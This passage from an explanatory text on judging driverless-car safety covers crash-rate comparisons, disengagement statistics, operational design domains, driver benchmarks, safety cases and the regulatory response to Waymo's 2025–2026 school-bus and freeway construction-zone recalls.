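The IIHS study identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, which stopped its driverless service in 2023, and 10 involving Zoox. It could not calculate a crash rate for either company. IIHS says that Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily and that other companies do not. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not mileage.

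Jang included every company by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46 times.

A fleet can have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than another fleet and still have them at a higher rate. Suppose that over the same distance, fleet A has 100 crashes, 10 of them single-vehicle, and fleet B has 400, 20 of them single-vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes make up 10 percent of A's total and 5 percent of B's, but B has twice as many.

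For rear-end crashes, Jang used the number of times a car was struck as a rough substitute for mileage. In the more severe crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. This supports the IIHS finding, although a car that brakes abruptly would also get a better ratio by causing others to hit it. The ratio was similar without Waymo, but there were too few crashes to conclude much about the other companies.

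Jang also found that towing, a common sign of a serious crash, is an unreliable one for driverless cars. Operators had only their own vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle needed a tow in 159. A fleet operator may tow a car with a broken sensor even though a person would have driven it home.

### Disengagements

Before driverless cars had covered enough miles to produce useful crash rates, people often compared companies by their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands control to a safety driver or the driver takes over. For years, California required companies that tested automated cars on public roads to report their disengagements and miles, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile.

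*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) explains why the resulting ranking is misleading. California's motor vehicle department collected the reports to document each company's testing, not to compare companies. Each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, and the reports left out simulation and tests on private roads or in other states. California has since adopted broader reporting rules, which also makes comparisons over time difficult.

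Suppose one company tests on quiet suburban roads and has a disengagement every 10,000 miles, while another tests downtown and has one every 2,000. The second company may still have the better system, because downtown driving is harder. Its engineers may even have chosen downtown because they were no longer learning anything from suburban tests.

A company could also improve its disengagement rate by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. Counts of how often people intervene in a robot's work have the same weakness. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody is in the car to disengage the system. Waymo's cars can still get information from remote staff in unusual situations, so its crash rate reflects how the cars perform with that help.

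### New software and new places

All of these rates describe past driving, and Waymo keeps changing its software. Its published figures combine every version that has driven without a human driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each new release as a possible jump in risk, whereas insurers expect risk among human drivers to change gradually.

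To show that a new release has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Waymo would need about 14 million miles (3/0.21) without one. The fleet now drives that far in less than a month. Earlier versions had about 0.011 serious crashes per million miles, so showing that the new release is no worse would take about 270 million miles without one. Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

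More frequent events can give an earlier warning. At the current rate, 20 million miles would produce about 13 injury crashes. If a new release doubled the rate, there would be about 27, and the company would very likely notice within five or six weeks. This works only if the new fault also causes minor injuries. A fault that caused rare but deadly crashes might not show up in the injury count.

A new city raises a similar problem. In the same paper on insurance, Jang analyzed 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, and estimated each city's crash rate as a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate. If a city had eight crashes per million miles, the overall average was five, and the city's own rate got a weight of 0.4, the estimate would be about six. The actual weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so every city's estimate depended more on the overall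 average than on its own record.

An insurer has no record for a city where Waymo has never driven, so it has to rely entirely on records from other cities and on how similar those cities are. Jang tried measuring similarity from street layouts, population and human crashes, but calculated that it would take about 12 cities to detect whether this improves the predictions. Waymo's 271 million miles of safety data also contain almost no evidence about driving on snow, because the cities they cover have no appreciable snowfall.

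The published comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. In the areas that IIHS studied, 22 percent of human drivers' crashes happened on freeways. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds, so a low crash rate on city streets isn't enough to establish how safe the cars would be on freeways.

### Failures that a whole fleet shares

The Poisson calculation assumes that one crash doesn't make another more likely. This is nearly true for human drivers, since one person's mistake rarely affects a driver across town. But Waymo's cars share software, and the company has had to recall it across the fleet. A bad update or a cyberattack could affect hundreds of cars on the same day.

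Suppose such a failure happens once every five years on average and causes 100 serious crashes. At 200 million miles a year, this would add 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, about nine times Waymo's present rate and nearly half the human benchmark. Yet the fleet would have a 67 percent chance of going two years without such a failure, and its safety record would look excellent until one happened.

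More cars on the road don't make up for a short record when they all share the same fault. The relevant exposure is the number of years in service, or perhaps the number of software releases. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Even if it has had no disaster from a shared fault in six years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/6 per year, or one every two years.

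## Deciding that a system is competent enough to operate

A Go program can play without anyone's permission, but a driverless taxi can't carry paying passengers in California until the Department of Motor Vehicles permits the driving and the Public Utilities Commission approves the passenger service. Both agencies have to decide on limited evidence, because the service has no final result to wait for, and they may have to change their decisions later.

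Designers and regulators consider more than a crash rate when they permit a system to operate. They specify where it may work, how it must behave there, what it does when it can't continue, how well it has to perform and how they will check it afterward.

### Where the system may work

An operational design domain is the set of conditions a developer has designed a system to handle. For a driverless car, these include places, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. For a parcel robot, they might be dry boxes of up to 5 kilograms, normal warehouse lighting and a belt that moves no faster than half a meter per second.

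A developer can make a weak system look good by choosing an easy domain. Suppose one robot handles only small boxes, which make up 60 percent of the parcels, and sorts 99.9 percent of those boxes correctly. Another handles every parcel and sorts 99 percent correctly. The small-box robot has the higher success rate but leaves 40 percent of the parcels to people, so an evaluator should report how much of the requested work falls within the system's domain.

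Some conditions are also hard for the system to detect. A car can measure its speed, but it can't see flooding beyond the next bend. When Waymo recalled its cars in 2026 because of a problem with flooded roads, its interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on their operation and update their maps, according to a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Bad weather is only a rough sign of flooding, so such limits probably also keep cars off many safe roads.

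### What happens when it can't continue

A system also needs a fallback for when conditions fall outside its domain or a part fails. SAE International, an engineering association, calls the goal a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. If a person is at the wheel, the car can first ask them to take over. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. A driverless taxi has to reach that condition itself, perhaps with advice from remote staff.

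Good driving in the city is weak evidence that a car is ready for freeways, because stopping takes much more room at freeway speeds. At 60 miles an hour, a car braking gently, at 3 meters per second squared, takes about nine seconds and 120 meters to stop. At 25 miles an hour, it takes less than four seconds and about 21 meters. To stop equally gently for a closed lane, the car on the freeway has to recognize the closure almost six times farther ahead.

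A stopped car can be a hazard too. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck between railroad crossings and stopped at intersections during a power outage. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but a power outage can stop many at once, and they may block an ambulance. Evaluators should test the fallback for a whole fleet as well as for a single car.

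### Three standards for a driver

To set a passing mark for a self-driving system, someone has to choose a human driver to compare it with. The average driver is the easiest choice because crash records already exist. But that average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

Waymo also compares its software with a stricter standard called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a computer model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. Engineers recreate a dangerous situation in simulation and run both the model and Waymo's software through it.

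Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second, or about 45 miles an hour, when an obstacle appears 50 meters ahead. Every driver brakes at 7 meters per second squared. A driver who responds after one second needs 20 + 20² / (2 × 7), or about 49 meters, and stops just in time. A distracted driver who responds after 2.5 seconds has already covered the 50 meters and hits the obstacle at full speed. If the automated system responds after 1.2 seconds, it hits the obstacle at 6 meters per second. That is far better than the distracted driver and worse than the attentive one. (Waymo's model doesn't use a fixed response time. It estimates one from how quickly the danger becomes apparent.)

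In 2022, Waymo published a comparison of its software with the NIEON model on 16 fatal Arizona crashes it had reconstructed. The NIEON model prevented 10 of them (62.5 percent) and Waymo's software prevented 12 (75 percent), a difference of only two crashes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the test for careless driving in British law, which is whether someone drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to a particular piece of driving, so 20 years without a crash does not excuse running a red light. A separate part of the Act requires a self-driving vehicle to have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offense.

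| Standard | How an evaluator applies it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Compare crash rates over the same kind of driving | Dangerous acts that rarely cause a crash |
| NIEON | Simulate both drivers in the same conflict | Bad decisions that come before any conflict |
| Careful and competent driver | Judge the driving against what the law expects | Nothing in principle, but it comes without numbers |

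An operator could reasonably use the average to measure the effect on public safety, NIEON to test emergency responses, and the British standard to assess ordinary conduct. The British standard is the hardest to apply because two experts can disagree about what a careful driver would have done.

### From a standard to a passing mark

Regulation No. 157 shows how precise a passing mark can be. Suppose a slower car cuts in front of the automated one. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the moment the other car enters the lane, is more than

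v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 meters per second squared, and 0.35 seconds is for reacting. If the automated car is 10 meters per second faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 meters. With a smaller gap, the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

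A formula like this works for a single maneuver on one kind of road, but nobody could write one for every situation a city taxi meets. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft regulation for automated driving in general, which relies more on the manufacturer's own evidence. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, pass an audit of how it manages safety, let the authorities test the vehicle, and report on the vehicle's performance in service. The draft still needed approval from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that adopts vehicle rules.

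The British government has to solve the same problem in its principles. It asked for evidence on how to write them in the summer of 2025, and planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. If the principles include no numbers, the officials who authorize each vehicle will have to set their own or rely on judgment.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on freeways in dry weather", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

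UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, explains what such a case should contain. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was its principal author. The standard lists topics that the developer has to address and requires an independent assessment of the argument. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim in the case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false or at least doubtful, even if nobody has been hurt. Part of an invented case for freeway driving might look like this.

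| Claim | Evidence before launch | Indicator in service |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognizes signs that close a ramp | Tests with real and staged signs | Drives past a closure sign |
| The car stays out of a lane closed by cones, even to avoid debris | Simulations with both cones and debris | Entries between cones |
| The map contains planned closures | Comparison with the highway agency's schedule | Closures that a car discovers only on arrival |

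These indicators give earlier warning than a count of injuries. If one entry in 100 led to an injury, a company that waited for an injury would see about 100 entries first.

Waymo has published much of its approach. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) divides hazards by whether they come from the system's design (such as a failed sensor), its driving behavior, or the running of the service (such as a passenger leaving a door open). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) gives criteria for approving each new software release. Waymo's methods include simulated driving to predict crash risk, comparisons with NIEON, and checks on road rules and cybersecurity. The company can therefore reject a release that would lower the crash rate but break an important rule. The published criteria mostly omit numerical thresholds, so outsiders can judge whether Waymo checks the right things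 but not whether it is strict enough.

### The risk of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. If a company asks engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and tend to explain away contrary evidence. Leveson would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous.

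In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for so long. They missed the hazards that probably caused the fire.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument is easier to challenge than an unwritten one. Its writers can list reasons why each claim might be false, an independent assessor can add more, and the company can set the thresholds for its indicators before it sees the results. These measures should help, but they depend on someone having the data, the authority and a reason to look for faults. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA generally steps in after a problem appears. A safety case that the same company writes, approves and monitors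 deserves less trust than one that an outsider has tried to refute.

### A school-bus fix that may not have worked

In much of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and children may be crossing. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for a school bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, the software also had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A new release changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behavior, and it sometimes classified a car as blocking the school bus and wrongly put moving out of the way ahead of staying stopped.

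Waymo sent a correction to every affected car between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In December, its Safety Board considered the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The figures on human drivers matter if the standard is the average driver, but they would be no excuse under the British standard, because a careful driver stops for a school bus.

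The school district in Austin had recorded 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report, and in one case a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at the times the district requested. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating them.

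In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). A query is a request for answers, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its filing and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

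"Most" is hard to interpret without the dates of the incidents. Installation ended eight weeks after the first known incident and about 50 weeks before the query. If incidents were spread over all 50 weeks, the fix could have cut the weekly number by more than 80 percent and most incidents would still have come after it. If they stopped in early March, the later period was only about 15 weeks, and the fix can't have cut the weekly number by more than about half. School holidays and the growth of the fleet complicate both calculations.

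Waymo's recall report shows that every affected car received the new software. A recall is normally complete once the fix is installed, which works well for a faulty brake hose because the new part is known to be sound. With driving software, the company also has to show that the behavior that prompted the recall has stopped.

The number of vehicles differs between these actions because they cover different parts of a growing fleet.

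| Federal action | Vehicles | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation system with certain software releases |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation system, able to use freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars in the review of the earlier fix |
| Two recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 each | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet |

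### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo cars entered construction zones the following spring. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

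The committee restricted freeway driving again, and Waymo later recalled the software. The new version recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the update on June 16 and returning cars to freeways on June 25.

Nine days was too short to test the fix on public freeways. The 13 entries happened on three days within about five weeks, or roughly one such day every 12 or 13 days. Waymo would have needed more than a month of full freeway service without an entry to be 95 percent confident that the fix had any effect, by the same reasoning that gives an upper limit of 3/n for a crash rate. The true requirement may be shorter, since the April restrictions limited driving for some of that time. Waymo therefore had to rely on simulations, closed tracks and supervised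 driving, and the soundness of its decision to resume depended on the quality of those tests.

Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the repeated failures called the company's process for validating quick fixes into question, and he asked why Waymo had not treated the fixes as recalls from the start. The required behavior, staying out of a closed lane, was the same in each incident. A safety case for freeway driving has to cover all the likely ways of failing at it, even if the incidents had different causes that engineers need to distinguish, such as missing a sign on a ramp and driving between cones to avoid something else.

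The problem returned in the fall, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). They included three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, which the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to November 5. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo updated its software that day to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. On November 9, three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

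### California's restriction and the two recalls

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the corrective action after May. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain before the restriction can be lifted. The company also paused driverless freeway service in its other markets.

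Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes, the problem that led to the restriction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from this problem but was still working on a remedy. The other recall concerned intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had already finished updating the cars for that problem on November 6.

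Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if 24 percent of entries led to a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen 5 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker still because some cars entered together and may have met the same conditions. A worker on foot has little protection against a car at freeway speed.

Only the British standard applies directly to the DMV's concern, since a careful and competent driver stays out of a closed lane. Waymo's low crash rates don't address that concern. The company's published comparison excludes freeways, and even a crash rate that included them would hardly reflect a dangerous act that had not yet hurt anyone. NIEON measures how well a driver escapes a conflict, but in an empty closed lane there may be no conflict, and the mistake is being there at all.

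Evaluators also need to know how often a system faced the situation that calls for a required behavior, so that they can tell a rare lapse from a common one. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, or nearly 3 million between October 1 and November 9, so 11 entries into closed freeway lanes come to about one in 260,000 trips. But most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane. If the cars met closed lanes 2,000 times in that period, they drove into one about once in every 180 encounters, which would be a poor record for any driver.

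Narrowing the domain means that some riders take longer trips on city streets, and others use a human driver, who might also make mistakes on the freeway. But the DMV restricted only the part of the service where the cars had repeatedly failed and left the city service running, which seems a proportionate use of an operational design domain. The limits on Waymo's cars had also changed before.

| Date | Change | Decision by |
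|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | California approves a larger domain | DMV |
| April 2026 | Tighter weather limits after the flooding problem | Waymo |
| April 2026 | Freeway restrictions after the Phoenix entries | Waymo |
| May 19, 2026 | Freeway restrictions after the Bay Area entries | Waymo |
| June 25, 2026 | Cars begin to return to freeways | Waymo |
| November 11, 2026 | No driverless cars on California freeways | DMV |
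| By November 17, 2026 | Freeway pause in other markets | Waymo |

The approval in the first row comes from Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* to the Public Utilities Commission. Local reporting dates the June return to late July, perhaps because the cars returned to freeways before passenger trips there resumed.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which is one way to collect the evidence the DMV wants. Its cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closed lanes in a row without entering one to show with 95 percent confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. The specialists would have to let each car commit to a lane before taking over, or record what the car was about to do. Staged closures on a private track could supply many of the encounters, provided they vary as much as real ones, with missing cones, faded signs and workers who wave traffic through.
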